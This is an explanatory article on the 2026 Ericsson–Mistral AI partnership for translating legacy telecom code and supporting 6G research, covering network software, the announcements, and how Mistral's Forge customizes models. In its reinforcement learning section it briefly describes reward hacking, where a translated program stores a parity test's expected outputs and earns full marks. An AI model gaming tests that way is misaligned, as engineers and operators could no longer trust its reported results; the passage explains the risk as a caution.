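# The Ericsson and Mistral AI partnership on AI for telecom networks

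## Background: the two companies, mobile network software and 6G

Ericsson is a Swedish company that makes equipment and software for mobile phone networks. Mistral AI is a French company that develops large language models, the technology behind chatbots and coding assistants. In February 2026 the two companies announced that they would jointly build AI agents to translate old program code, help with research on 6G (the next generation of mobile networks) and handle complex workflows inside Ericsson's Networks organization. Much network software is old. Translating its code and supporting research are tasks that AI would do for engineers, outside the live network.

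### What Ericsson sells, and to whom

Ericsson's main customers are mobile operators, the companies that sell phone subscriptions. An operator holds the right to use certain radio frequencies and runs the network, but it seldom designs its own equipment and instead buys it from a handful of suppliers. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ describes Ericsson and Nokia as the two Western suppliers. The research firm Dell'Oro ranks Ericsson second in the world for radio equipment, behind China's Huawei, and RTÉ attributes that position mainly to a $14 billion contract with the US operator AT&T.

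Ericsson's *Annual Report 2025* reports sales of 237 billion Swedish kronor and about 89,000 employees. The Networks segment, which makes radio equipment, brought in 64% of sales, and Cloud Software and Services, which is responsible for the software at the centre of a network, brought in 26%. By the end of 2025 Ericsson had supplied 206 live 5G networks in 85 countries, and by its own count its equipment carried about half of all mobile traffic outside China. A mistake in widely used Ericsson code can therefore affect many people.

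In October 2026 Ericsson's new chief executive, Per Narvinger, called the mobile network market stagnant and warned that more expensive components would reduce margins in the coming year, according to trend.at's *Ericsson mit Gewinneinbruch im Quartal* (2026). These conditions give Ericsson a reason to cut the cost of writing software, although it presents the Mistral work as a way to deliver software faster and improve networks, not as a savings programme.

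### From a phone to the internet and back

When someone opens a web page on a 5G phone, the phone splits the request into packets, small pieces of data that each carry an address, and signals the nearest base station for permission to send them. A base station consists of antennas and radio units, usually on a mast or roof, and a computer called the baseband unit, which may be at the foot of the mast or kilometres away.

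The radio unit turns the incoming waves into a stream of numbers, and the baseband software recovers the phone's data from them. This is hard because the signal arrives weak, mixed with noise and smeared by reflections from buildings. The software checks the result for errors and has the phone resend any damaged data. It also handles scheduling, which means choosing which phone may send next and on which frequencies. 5G divides time into slots, and in a common configuration a slot lasts half a millisecond, so the scheduler must divide the frequencies among phones 2,000 times a second in every cell (the area that one set of antennas covers). Antennas, radios and baseband computers together make up the radio access network, or RAN.

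From the base station the packet travels over fibre or a microwave link to the core network, which is mostly software on servers in the operator's data centres. When the phone was switched on, the core checked that its SIM card belonged to a valid subscriber, and it has kept track of roughly where the phone is since then. The core applies the limits of the subscription, records the data used and passes the packet on to the internet. The reply takes the same route in reverse, and the scheduler must assign it a slot too.

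A phone call on a modern network works the same way. The phone splits speech into pieces of about 20 milliseconds and sends each as a packet, while another group of servers rings the other phone and sets up the connection. If the caller is on a train, one base station after another has to take over the call without a noticeable gap.

Every step involves software, but the kinds differ. Baseband code sits close to the hardware, and some of it runs on chips Ericsson designed. Core software is more like what a bank or a large website runs, with databases and long-lived server programs. The operator's staff configure and watch the network through management software, which sits above both. This top layer can also host rApps, applications that adjust the radio network over seconds or longer. An AI tool that does well on one kind of code may do badly on another, so a result reported for "telecom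 software" in general may not apply to every kind.

### What "carrier-grade" asks of a program

The February announcement includes a promise to respect the requirements of "carrier-grade" networks but does not define the term. "Carrier" is an older word for operator, and "carrier-grade" is industry shorthand rather than a single pass-or-fail standard. In practice, it covers timing, availability and length of service.

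Timing is strictest in the baseband. If the scheduler has 0.5 milliseconds to make a decision and takes 0.7, even a good decision is useless. A large language model can take seconds to write an answer, so it could not do the scheduler's job, but it can help write the scheduler's code. That code still has to meet the deadline. A translated program that produces the right results too slowly has failed, and a test that compares only the outputs of the old and new versions would not detect the failure.

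The traditional availability target is "five nines", meaning that the system works 99.999% of the time. *The development of the HiPE system* (Johansson, Pettersson and colleagues, 2002), which describes a compiler for telecom software, equates this to less than five minutes of downtime a year, though the exact figure is nearer 5.3 minutes. A ten-minute restart would use up almost two years' allowance, so updates have to be installed while calls are running.

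How long equipment stays in service probably matters more for this partnership. Operators expect equipment to work for a decade or longer, and they keep old networks running after new ones open. The first 2G networks started in 1991, and many operators still run 2G alongside 4G and 5G. A supplier therefore has to keep correcting and securing software whose developers may have retired.

### How network software becomes legacy code

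Legacy code is old software that is still in use but hard to maintain because its language is now rarely used, its documentation is scarce, or few of the people who wrote it are still available. It often stays in use because it works, so it is not necessarily bad code.

In the 1970s, no ordinary programming language suited telephone exchanges, which have to handle thousands of calls at once and never stop, so Ericsson made its own, PLEX (Programming Language for Exchanges), for its AXE exchanges. PLEX was closely tied to the AXE system and its processors, and hardly anyone outside Ericsson and its customers had a reason to learn it.

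Ericsson later designed a second language, Erlang, for much the same problem. An Erlang program consists of many very small processes, which share no memory and communicate only by sending each other messages. A process can be notified when another terminates, so the program can recover from a fault in one call without disturbing the others. Johansson and colleagues also describe how Erlang updates a running system. The system loads the new version of a module (a unit of code) next to the old one. Running processes keep using the old version until they next call the module by its full name, which switches them to the new version. Once no process uses the old code, the system removes it. Anyone who translates such a program into a language without this mechanism has to provide it another way, because the operator depends on it even though it doesn't show in the program's ordinary output.

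Commercial Erlang programs often ran to more than half a million lines, and even a well-maintained program of that size becomes outdated as the hardware and software it depends on change. The HiPE compiler project, for example, began in 1996 and went through four major revisions by 2002. Johansson and colleagues attributed these partly to their own design choices, but mainly to changes in the Ericsson system they were building on. Their first version also targeted SPARC processors, which Ericsson said were then the most common general-purpose machines for Erlang. SPARC has since almost disappeared from the market.

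Rewriting old code is risky because it contains decisions that nobody wrote down. An odd delay might be there because one phone model had a fault fifteen years ago, with no other record of the reason. Deleting it might do nothing, or it might drop calls in one country. With a target of 99.999% availability, leaving the code alone is the safer choice in any given year. But each year fewer people understand the code, and rewriting it gets harder. Automatic translation might break this pattern by making the rewrite much less work, although engineers would still have to check whether the new program behaves like the old one.

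PLEX and Erlang are included here as history, not as known parts of the present project. The 2026 announcement refers to "legacy code translation" but does not name the source or target language, and neither does a short customer page that Mistral (2026) published in May. The choice of language matters for judging the work because language models learn a programming language from examples. Ericsson released Erlang as open source, so plenty of Erlang code is on the public internet, while PLEX code stayed largely inside the company. A model trained only on public text would therefore have seen far more Erlang than PLEX.

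### 6G and who defines it

Phones from one maker work on networks from another because both follow the same published specifications. The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), a partnership of regional standards organizations from Europe, North America and Asia, writes these specifications. It began with 3G and kept its name for later generations. Engineers from companies such as Ericsson, Nokia, Huawei and Qualcomm do the drafting, proposing technical solutions at 3GPP meetings and arguing for them until the group agrees. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, sets the overall requirements for each generation and judges whether the proposed radio technologies meet them. Its name for 6G is IMT-2030.

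6G is still a set of specifications in development, with the first commercial networks expected around 2030. Companies start developing the technology before the specifications are final. *Ericsson and Intel collaborate to accelerate AI-Native 6G* (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, 2026) notes that Nokia and the test-equipment maker Rohde & Schwarz have worked on an AI-powered 6G receiver years before proposals are due at the ITU. A company whose ideas enter the standard has a head start in building products for it and may hold patents that others must license.

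Ericsson's overview of its plans, *Telecom AI*, states that 6G will be "fully AI-native from day one", with AI in every layer of the network. This design goal is different from the subject of the Mistral agreement. AI inside a radio is usually a small neural network trained on radio measurements, and it must produce its output within the deadlines described above. The AI-assisted development for 6G research mentioned in the announcement is software that helps researchers do their work.

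### Mistral AI, language models and agents

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. It takes a piece of text as input and outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. A program picks one of the likely continuations, adds it to the text and runs the formula again, repeating this to build an answer. Training adjusts the weights, using an enormous amount of text, until the predictions are good. More training then makes the model follow instructions. The same method produces program code, which is also text. Because the method produces likely continuations, a typical fault is a call to a plausible-looking function that does not exist.

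A model can use information from a company's internal documents only if they were in its training text or are included in its input. With retrieval, when an engineer asks a question, a search program finds the relevant documents or code and adds them to the input along with the question. This doesn't change the model's weights, and if a document is updated, the next answer can draw on the new version.

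An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. To translate a module of old code, for example, the model outputs a request for a file, and the surrounding software adds the file's contents to the model's input. The model writes a new version, and the software compiles it, runs the tests and returns any error messages. The model then revises the code until the tests pass or the agent reaches a limit on time or cost. An agent can correct some of its own mistakes this way, but only those that the tools reveal. Ericsson uses the term more broadly, for systems that use planning algorithms to sense, adapt and act. These systems need not include a language model.

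Mistral builds models of this kind and tools for making agents from them. Former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded the company in Paris in 2023 (Glover, *Mistral AI*). It has grown quickly. In September 2026 it announced €3 billion in new funding at a valuation above €21 billion, and said it had more than 125 large corporate customers (Mistral, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*). It is still small compared with its American rivals (Kobie, 2026, *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round*).

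Mistral differs most from OpenAI and Anthropic in what it lets customers obtain. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private, so customers send text to servers run by the developer or a cloud partner and receive text back. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, including its largest, the one-trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4, so customers can download them, run the models on their own machines and train them further. Such models are called open-weight. Their developers can still keep the training data secret, and the licence may restrict how the weights are used. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reported plans for a custom licence for Large 4. Running a model oneself can also be expensive. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model alone take up a terabyte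 of memory, which requires a group of specialized processors.

Mistral publishes model weights, as do Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. It is also based in Europe and does custom work, offering to adapt models to a company's own data and run them either in Mistral's data centres or on the customer's premises. Running them on the premises is attractive to a manufacturer whose source code is among its most valuable secrets, because the code can stay on site.

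## What the companies have said about the partnership

Ericsson and Mistral announced the partnership in a short joint press release on 19 February 2026. *Ericsson and Mistral AI Team Up to Boost 6G Research* (Benamara, 2026) summarized the release the same day. The release is still the fullest account of the agreement, though an interview with a Mistral manager in March and a few lines on Mistral's website have added a little.

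### The announcement of 19 February

Ericsson and Mistral list three uses. The first is "automation of legacy code translation", which could mean a tool that drafts new code for an engineer to correct, an agent that translates and tests whole modules by itself, or something in between. The second is "AI-assisted development for 6G research". This most naturally means that AI helps researchers write the software they need, such as simulations of radio signals. But Dag Lindbo of Ericsson describes the same work in the release as "informing 6G research", which could also include searching technical literature or proposing ideas. The third is "custom AI agents for complex workflows in Ericsson's Networks organization". The companies give no example of such a workflow, but it might be sorting fault reports or preparing a software release.

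The companies also promise to "jointly research and co-develop" agents "tailored to Ericsson's data and engineering environments". An engineering environment is the set of tools programmers use, including the source code repository, compilers and test systems. A general coding agent would lack the information needed to start a test on Ericsson's own hardware. Engineers can tailor an agent by connecting it to these tools and to internal documents, or by training the model on the company's code. Marjorie Janiewicz, Mistral's chief revenue officer, says in the release that "we're customizing models that have deep domain knowledge", so the plan probably includes training.

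Ericsson is also a "design partner for the platform", meaning an early customer that tries a product while the maker is still building it and reports what is missing or broken. The release does not name the platform, but it is almost certainly Forge, Mistral's system for training custom models, which Mistral launched less than four weeks later. If so, Ericsson's engineers were to use Forge on real work before it was finished and help shape it. Mistral also has a reason to praise the project, since having a famous manufacturer among the first users helps it sell the platform to others.

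The two executives quoted in the release describe the work differently. Janiewicz, who works in sales, talks about "transforming networks from the ground up". Lindbo, who heads AI and emerging technologies in the Networks business, is more modest, saying that "AI for networks is about precision, not hype." Lindbo mentions code migration, 6G research and trustworthy agents, and expects them to "improve time to value for customers", meaning roughly that operators get useful software sooner. Lindbo's description fits the three uses. It is less clear how translating code or assisting researchers would transform a network from the ground up, though better-maintained software might make one more reliable.

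### What the release leaves out

The companies promise "measurable outcomes for customers" without saying what they will measure. For a code translation project, they could count the lines translated, the engineer-hours saved, the faults that appear after release, or the share of modules that pass a parity test (a check that the old and new programs give the same outputs for the same inputs). A project can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, a team can translate a lot of code quickly but produce a program that is hard to maintain. Unless the companies publish a target in advance, they could later pick whichever figure looks best.

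The release gives no price or duration, so an outsider cannot tell whether this is a trial with a dozen engineers or a programme for thousands. It also includes no exclusivity terms, so Ericsson may or may not be free to give the same tasks to another supplier, and Mistral may or may not be free to sell what it learns about telecom software to Nokia.

The release omits the models, the old and new programming languages and the amount of code, so the difficulty of the project can't be judged from it. Translating 50,000 lines of a language with plenty of public examples would be far easier than translating several million lines of a language that only Ericsson uses. The omissions don't suggest that anything is wrong with the project, because partnership announcements often leave out such details and Ericsson has good reasons not to give competitors and attackers a list of its oldest software.

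### A little more detail in March

Mistral launched Forge on 17 March, according to its news feed. A version of the launch text on the website of FCC Singapore, a French chamber of commerce, lists Ericsson, the chip-machine maker ASML and the European Space Agency among the organizations Mistral had already partnered with.

Elisa Salamanca, Mistral's head of product, said in an interview for VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models* that Mistral had worked with Ericsson to customize Codestral, its coding model, to translate legacy code into modern code. She said the work was difficult because it involved an internal Ericsson language so specialized that no off-the-shelf model had been exposed to it. She did not specify which version of Codestral they used, and Mistral has released several since May 2024.

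It is the most specific public statement about the project, but parts of it are odd. VentureBeat reports that Ericsson has "half a decade" of knowledge of the language, which is very short for legacy code, and describes it as a "calling language", which is not a standard term. Both may be speaking or transcription errors. "Half a century" and "coding language" would make more sense, and would fit PLEX, Ericsson's 1970s language for telephone exchanges. But neither company has mentioned PLEX, and Ericsson may well have other in-house languages, so identifying the language as PLEX is only a guess.

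Salamanca described the benefit as turning "a year-long manual migration process", in which each engineer needs six months of onboarding, into "something that's really more scalable and faster", but gave no figures for the new process. Checking the claim would require knowing how long the same migration takes with the customized model, how many engineers it needs and how much of the new code passes its tests.

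The date is another reason for caution. Forge launched less than four weeks after the February announcement, which is too little time to train a model and then complete a migration that used to take a year. The companies may well have started long before February, since Salamanca said that Mistral had been building Forge "behind the scenes". If they had not, Salamanca was describing what Mistral expected to happen.

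According to the interview, Mistral charges a licence fee for Forge, plus optional fees for preparing data and for Mistral scientists who work alongside the customer's staff. What Ericsson pays is unknown, and as a design partner it may have special terms.

### From May to December

On 21 May Mistral published a two-sentence customer page about Ericsson. It closely follows the February release and still describes code translation and 6G research as "initial work". It does not mention the custom agents for the Networks organization, perhaps for lack of space or because the companies have left them for later. A week afterwards Mistral held a summit for business customers. Its summary of the event, *AI Now Summit 2026* (Mistral AI, 2026), describes projects with Airbus, BMW and ASML but none with Ericsson.

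The relationship nevertheless seems to have lasted. In September, Mistral AI's customer list, *Bringing customers to the frontier*, still included the company. Ericsson's entry was one line with no figures, while the entry for the data company Snowflake included a claim of doubled accuracy. In October, Mistral AI's product page for Forge, *Build AI models that know your enterprise*, still displayed Ericsson's logo beside four others and listed code modernization among the platform's uses.

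Mistral sometimes publishes much more about a customer's project. Its *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* (September 2026) describes in detail how 40,000 lines of Fortran 77, an old scientific programming language, were moved to C++. It covers how the engineers checked the new program and two attempts that disappointed them before they settled on a method. Mistral does not name the customer, a European energy operator, which probably made it easier to write about failures. Mistral appears to have published nothing comparable on Ericsson.

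Ericsson has said even less. In its first-quarter results release of 17 April, Ericsson (2026) listed "AI native radios" among the strategic highlights and did not mention Mistral. On the second-quarter call, transcribed in AllMind's *Q2 2026 Telefonaktiebolaget LM Ericsson Earnings Call* (2026), the outgoing chief executive, Börje Ekholm, and his successor, Per Narvinger, both discussed AI in their opening remarks, but neither mentioned Mistral. Narvinger did include "how we build our products" among the things that AI is changing. He had run the Networks segment for a year and a half, including when the companies made the agreement, and now leads all of Ericsson. Mistral's absence from these reports is weak evidence about the project, because Ericsson's quarterly sales are around 50 billion kronor and a software agreement would have to be very large to merit a mention.

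As of early December 2026, neither company appears to have published measured results from the partnership, such as the number of lines of code translated, test scores, hours saved or findings on 6G. The trade press does not seem to have reported any either.

The available statements are good evidence of the companies' intentions and roles. Ericsson is unlikely to claim a design partnership that did not exist, and Salamanca's description of the work to customize Codestral is believable. The statements are weak evidence of performance, because both companies benefit from a good impression and neither has given outsiders anything to check. Ericsson does quote figures for AI elsewhere in its business. Blackman (2026) reports in *Ready AI-RAN value in custom ASICs, says Ericsson* that Narvinger cited a 10% gain in spectrum efficiency, the amount of data a network can carry on given frequencies,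 when he defended the use of Ericsson's own chips for AI in the radio network in October.

Ericsson's accounts are unlikely to show whether Mistral's models reduce its development costs. In October 2025, four months before the Mistral announcement, IEEE ComSoc's *Ericsson’s revenue drops, profits soar* reported that Ekholm had told investors the company had reduced its headcount by about 6,000 in a year by "leveraging new ways of working, and that of course includes AI". If development costs fall further, the cause could be Mistral's models, other AI tools or ordinary cost-cutting, and the published totals would look the same.

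### Agents for Ericsson's engineers or for operators

Several trade publications presented the agents as tools for mobile operators. Le Maistre, in *Ericsson targets telco automation with Mistral AI tie-up*, wrote that the partners plan agents that "can help telcos", then quoted the list of uses, which ends with workflows in Ericsson's own organization. Sbeglia Nin put network operations in the headline of *Ericsson, Mistral AI target AI for network ops*, but the article describes agents for Ericsson's engineering environments. DevTelecoms' *Ericsson, Mistral AI team up to develop AI agents for next-generation networks* describes the workflow agents as agents "to optimise network operations", a phrase that does not appear in the release. ICT Business' *Ericsson and Mistral to Collaborate on AI Solutions* correctly describes them as "custom agents for use within Ericsson Networks".

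The mistake is easy to make because "Networks" is the name of a business unit as well as an ordinary word, and the companies open their release with the aim of making networks "smarter, more efficient, and more trusted". They also mention faster decisions in "product development and deployment", and deployment can include installing software at an operator's sites. The release contains no closer reference to an operator's live network.

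If an agent inside Ericsson writes faulty code, reviewers and testers have a chance to catch it before it reaches any phone user, but an agent that changes settings in a live network could cause a fault within minutes. Evidence that a model is good enough for engineering work would therefore not show that it is safe to use for operating a network.

Ericsson does offer agents to operators. Le Maistre notes that Ericsson had launched Agentic rApp-as-a-Service only days earlier, and that the network operations team at Vivo, Telefónica's Brazilian subsidiary, was already testing it. The release does not connect that product with Mistral.

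### The "sovereign supplier" reading

Le Maistre also called the partnership "a strategic step towards becoming a sovereign supplier" of telecom AI for European operators. "Sovereign" here roughly means that Europeans could use the technology without depending on companies or governments elsewhere. TeckNexus similarly saw the deal as a way for European operators to get AI that meets their requirements on data location, security and the EU's AI Act, and cited Mistral's plan to invest €1.2 billion in a data centre in Sweden.

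The release does not contain the words "sovereign" or "Europe". The closest it comes is the standard paragraph about Mistral at the end, which describes the company as independent and headquartered in France. The partnership could make operators less dependent on foreign AI only if Ericsson supplied them with something that runs on Mistral's models, and the companies announced no such product. Ericsson may have chosen Mistral partly to keep control of its own source code. That would benefit Ericsson, but it would not change how much an operator that bought the resulting software depends on foreign AI.

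Later events have added little support for the sovereign-supplier idea. In August 2026 Mistral announced that five companies had agreed to pay in advance for computing capacity that it has yet to build in Europe, with terms of around five years and no early exit. The Next Web's *Five of Europe’s biggest companies just bought compute Mistral has not built* lists them as ASML, Amadeus, Capgemini, Caisse des Dépôts and CMA CGM. Ericsson would have had a reason to join them if it meant to provide Mistral-based AI to operators across Europe, though it could also run the models on its own machines or the operators'. For now the idea is a forecast by journalists and analysts, but Ericsson could still make it come true by putting Mistral's models into a product.

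### Ericsson's other suppliers, and Nokia's use of Google

Ericsson also uses AI from sources other than Mistral. The company builds its own tools and develops AI for its own products, "but in-house we're using the best tools that are available", its technology chief, Erik Ekudden, said in *Ericsson's CTO sees agents completely transforming enterprise software*, an interview on FastForward, a venture investor's site. He said AI coding tools had brought the biggest early success because they were more mature than tools for other kinds of work. Staff could try them in sandboxes (closed test areas), and some built their own.

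Ekudden named no suppliers. The interview is undated, but it describes Ericsson as almost 150 years old, an age the company reached in 2026, so it may predate the Mistral agreement. If the policy still holds, Mistral has to compete with other suppliers. An engineer who writes C++ or Python can use a general coding assistant from any developer whose terms Ericsson accepts. The case for a custom model is strongest for the in-house language that Salamanca described.

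Ericsson also has more than one option for hardware. The IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog reported in 2026 that it was collaborating with Intel on 6G. Narvinger defended Ericsson's own chips in October, but Blackman notes that the company may still adopt GPUs, the processors on which most large language models run. These choices concern AI inside the network, so they do not compete with Mistral's work, but they make it a little less likely that Ericsson has promised Mistral exclusivity, since it evidently prefers to have alternatives.

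TelecomTV's *What’s up with… DTW Ignite 2026, Ericsson, Nokia and Google* (2026) reported on 23 June that Nokia was integrating Gemini, Google's family of language models, into its software. The software is probably meant for operators, since the news came during DTW Ignite, a Copenhagen event where telecom suppliers present their products to operators. If so, Nokia's arrangement resembles what some of the press thought the Ericsson deal was, a language model built into a product for operators. Mistral's models are instead meant to help Ericsson's own engineers.

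Mistral is customizing a model for Ericsson, while Google supplies Nokia with Gemini but keeps its weights private. The tasks differ too, so the two deals cannot show which company chose the better model. A fair comparison would require giving both models the same job, such as translating the same modules of Ericsson's old code, and running the same tests on the results. Neither Ericsson nor Nokia appears to have published such a comparison.

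## How Mistral trains a custom model, and who controls it

With Forge, a company trains a Mistral model further on its own code and documents, then runs the result wherever it likes. Mistral AI's *Forge*, the product page for the platform, divides the work into data preparation, training, alignment (shaping how the model answers), evaluation, version management and inference (running the finished model). The page doesn't give a detailed procedure, and neither Mistral nor Ericsson has published the one they used to customize Codestral. The examples below with old network code therefore illustrate what each stage could do and don't describe the Ericsson project.

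### The base model and the data

Early coverage, such as *Mistral Debuts Forge to Bridge Enterprise AI Data Gap*, presented Forge as a way to train models "from scratch" on a company's own data. The American Bazaar notes that customers can also start from Mistral's open-weight models, and the Ericsson project started from Codestral. For code, starting from an existing model is nearly always better, because a company has too little text of its own. Ten million lines of old code, at about ten tokens (words or word fragments) a line, would provide 100 million tokens, while developers train large models on trillions. A model trained only on that code might produce plausible lines of the old language, but it could not follow an instruction because its training data would contain hardly any English.

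The engineers then collect source code, design documents, test cases and fault reports. They would normally remove duplicates, passwords and machine-generated files, and set some modules aside to test the model on code that was not in its training data. For a translation project, the most useful material is old modules paired with the new versions that engineers wrote by hand, but a company that has only begun to migrate has few of these pairs.

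Mistral's remedy is synthetic data, meaning examples that a model generates. Its product page offers such data for a customer's ordinary tasks and for rare cases that matter in production. In a translation project, a model could write thousands of short programs in the old language and their C++ equivalents. Ordinary software would compile and run both versions, then keep the pairs whose outputs match. But a base model that has never seen the old language writes it badly, so the programs that pass this check will mostly be simple. They also won't contain the undocumented decisions that make real legacy code hard to replace.

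### Continued pretraining

In continued pretraining, the model goes on predicting the next token, but now in the company's text. The training software adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

loss = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

T is the number of tokens in the text, xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave that token based on the tokens before it. Σ means the sum over all positions. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so a confident correct prediction adds almost nothing to the loss. In an invented language where every routine that receives a signal must end with the word RELEASE, a base model might give RELEASE a probability of 1%, which contributes 4.6. If training raises the probability to 90%, the contribution falls to 0.1. For each batch of text, the software calculates how to change every weight to reduce the loss, then makes a small change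 in that direction.

This stage doesn't need question-and-answer pairs, so a company can use nearly all of its data. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Mistral AI Reveals Frontier-Grade AI Models for Enterprise Workflows* repeats Mistral's statement that the model learns the vocabulary, reasoning patterns and constraints of the customer's environment. The claim about vocabulary is the easiest to believe, since learning it directly lowers the loss. The claim about constraints is more doubtful, because the loss is lowest when the model predicts the code as people wrote it, including the bugs and the practices the company has since banned. If half the old modules call an unsafe function, training makes the model more likely to call it too.

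### Fine-tuning

A model that predicts old code well will not necessarily translate it. For that, engineers use supervised fine-tuning, with examples that each contain a request x and a good answer y. Here x could be an old module with the instruction to rewrite it in C++, and y the version that an engineer approved. The loss is the same as before, except that only the tokens of the answer count:

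loss = −(1/T) · Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

T is now the length of the answer. The model reads the old module but gets no credit for predicting it.

Salamanca told VentureBeat that fine-tuning through a simple online service "gets you to a proof-of-concept state" and that customers must go beyond it to reach the performance they want. She was selling the alternative, but the loss formula has a weakness that supports her claim. It compares the model's output with one reference answer, token by token. The loss can therefore be high for a correct translation that names its variables differently, and low for one that matches the reference except that it sets a timer to 500 milliseconds instead of 50, even though the wrong timer is much worse in a phone network.

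Forge also includes Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. Training makes the preferred answer more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was in the starting model. A reviewer could use DPO to teach the company's style of error handling by choosing, from two versions that both work, the one that is easier to maintain.

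Changing all of a model's weights takes a lot of computation, so Mistral offers Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA), which takes less. LoRA leaves each large table of weights unchanged and adds a correction, the product of two thin tables. A full update to a 4,096 by 4,096 table changes 16.8 million numbers. With a correction of rank 16, the engineers train two tables of 4,096 by 16, or about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. This is usually enough to change the format or style of a model's output. It may be too little to teach the model a whole unfamiliar language, depending on the rank and the data.

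### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a program or a person scores them. Training then raises this quantity:

objective = E[r(x, y)] − β · E[log p(y | x) − log p₀(y | x)]

E means the average over answers y that the model itself produces. The reward r could be 1 if the translated module compiles and passes its parity test, and 0 otherwise. The second part is a penalty for drifting from the starting model p₀. It is zero when the model answers exactly as it did at the start, and it grows as the model gives more answers that p₀ would seldom have given. The number β sets the penalty's weight.

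To see the effect of β, suppose the starting model translates a construct correctly in 10% of its attempts, and a correct translation earns a reward of 1 while a wrong one earns 0. The objective is highest when the probability of each version is proportional to p₀ · e^(r/β), where p₀ is its starting probability and r is its reward. With β at 1, the probability of the correct version rises only to 23%. With β at 0.1, it rises above 99.9%. A low β lets the model change a lot, which improves it if the reward is right but can make it worse if the reward is wrong.

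The reward often doesn't quite match the goal. If a parity test covers twenty inputs, a program that just stores the twenty expected outputs earns full marks, and so does a correct translation that runs too slowly. On its product page, Mistral emphasizes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings supply the reward. For translated code, automatic tests are cheaper and more consistent, but human reviewers can spot a program that only stores the answers.

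There is good evidence that this stage can improve a coding model. Mistral reports that three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised its Large 4 model from 28% to 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test in which agents do programming work through a command line. *Introducing Mistral Large 4* adds that the model used the same reinforcement learning environment that customers get in Forge. A customer is unlikely to get the same gain in three weeks, because Mistral had its own data centres and researchers, and an old code base may have few modules with tests good enough to serve as a reward.

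### Forgetting, and how to notice it

Training a model only on the old language may make it worse at C++, because training adjusts the same weights that help it write C++, and the next-token loss does not penalize the loss of earlier abilities. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It would be a problem for a translation tool, which needs both languages.

The usual remedy is to mix general text and modern code into the new training data, so that the training loss rises if the earlier skill declines. Salamanca listed such "data mixing strategies" among the methods that Forge takes from Mistral's own model development. Smaller weight changes also help, as does LoRA, which lets engineers switch the correction off and recover the original model. The penalty in reinforcement learning gives only partial protection, because it compares the two models on the requests used in training, and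 skills not involved in those requests can still fade.

Mistral proposes evaluating the model against the customer's own goals instead of public benchmarks, and repeating a fixed set of tests every time the data or model version changes to catch any lost abilities. In the illustrative project, the team would have the model translate the modules it had set aside, run their parity tests, and check that the model can still write ordinary C++ and explain code in English. Forge keeps a record of each model, dataset and training run, so the team can go back to an earlier version if the new one is worse.

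The test modules have to stay out of training. In one of Salamanca's examples, Mistral helped a hedge fund develop its own benchmarks and then trained a model to do better on them. That is a sensible way to build a model, but the score on a benchmark used for training shows less about how the model will do on new work. To measure that, a customer needs a second set of tests, ideally one the supplier's staff has not seen.

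### Mistral Large 4 and the size of the machines

The cost of a custom model depends mostly on the size of the base model and on whether it is dense or a mixture of experts. A dense model uses all its weights for every token. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) presented three dense models, with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* describes a model that has 128 experts and uses 4 per token. The name "expert" is a bit misleading, because the routing develops during training and there is usually no expert for a particular subject such as telecoms.

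Large 4 is a much bigger version of the same idea. Mistral previewed it on 6 October 2026 and released the weights on 29 October. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* lists 1.05 trillion total parameters, of which 49 billion, or under 5%, are active per token. Some articles give 52 billion, which includes the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Mistral Large 4*. A model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, so Large 4 needs about 100 billion, while a dense model of the same size would need over 2 trillion.

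Memory does not shrink in the same way. The router may pick any expert for the next token, so all of them have to be loaded. The weights take up the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter:

| Bits per parameter | Calculation | Result | Published file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 1.05 trillion × 2 bytes | 2.1 TB | 2.1 TB |
| 8 | 1.05 trillion × 1 byte | 1.05 TB | 1.06 TB |
| 4 | 1.05 trillion × 0.5 bytes | 0.53 TB | 0.61 TB |

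The file sizes come from Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026). Mistral's main release is 8-bit, and outside developers made the 16-bit file from it. The 4-bit release is larger than calculated because some layers stay at 8 bits.

A server also needs memory for the requests it is processing. Eight Nvidia H200 processors hold 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves less than 70 gigabytes after the 8-bit weights are loaded. The setup that Digital Matters cites as tested uses sixteen H200s. Eight of the newer B300 processors hold 2.1 terabytes and can run the model on one server. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the 4-bit version fits on four B200s or B300s.

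Storing each weight in fewer bits makes it less exact. Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4* compares several compressed versions with the original by checking how often both rank the same next token first. A 4-bit version agrees 97.8% of the time, and the smallest version, at 233 gigabytes, agrees 90.6% of the time. A different token is not always worse, and Mistral found no loss of accuracy for its own 4-bit release on the tests it listed. But a customer should check accuracy again on a rare in-house language, since small differences matter most when the model's top choices had similar probabilities before compression.

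Training a model takes far more memory than running it. A common method keeps about 16 bytes per parameter, because it stores the weight, a more exact copy, the latest adjustment and two running averages. For Large 4 that comes to 17 terabytes, or eight B300 servers, not counting working memory. Codestral is smaller. Its first version, from 2024, had 22 billion parameters, so the same method needs about 350 gigabytes, and the finished weights take 44 gigabytes at 16 bits. If Ericsson used a model of that size, a single server could have held it.

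### What the customer controls

Mistral's main argument for Forge is that the customer keeps control. A company can train a model in Mistral's data centres or on its own machines. Salamanca said that Mistral does not see the data when a company uses its own machines.

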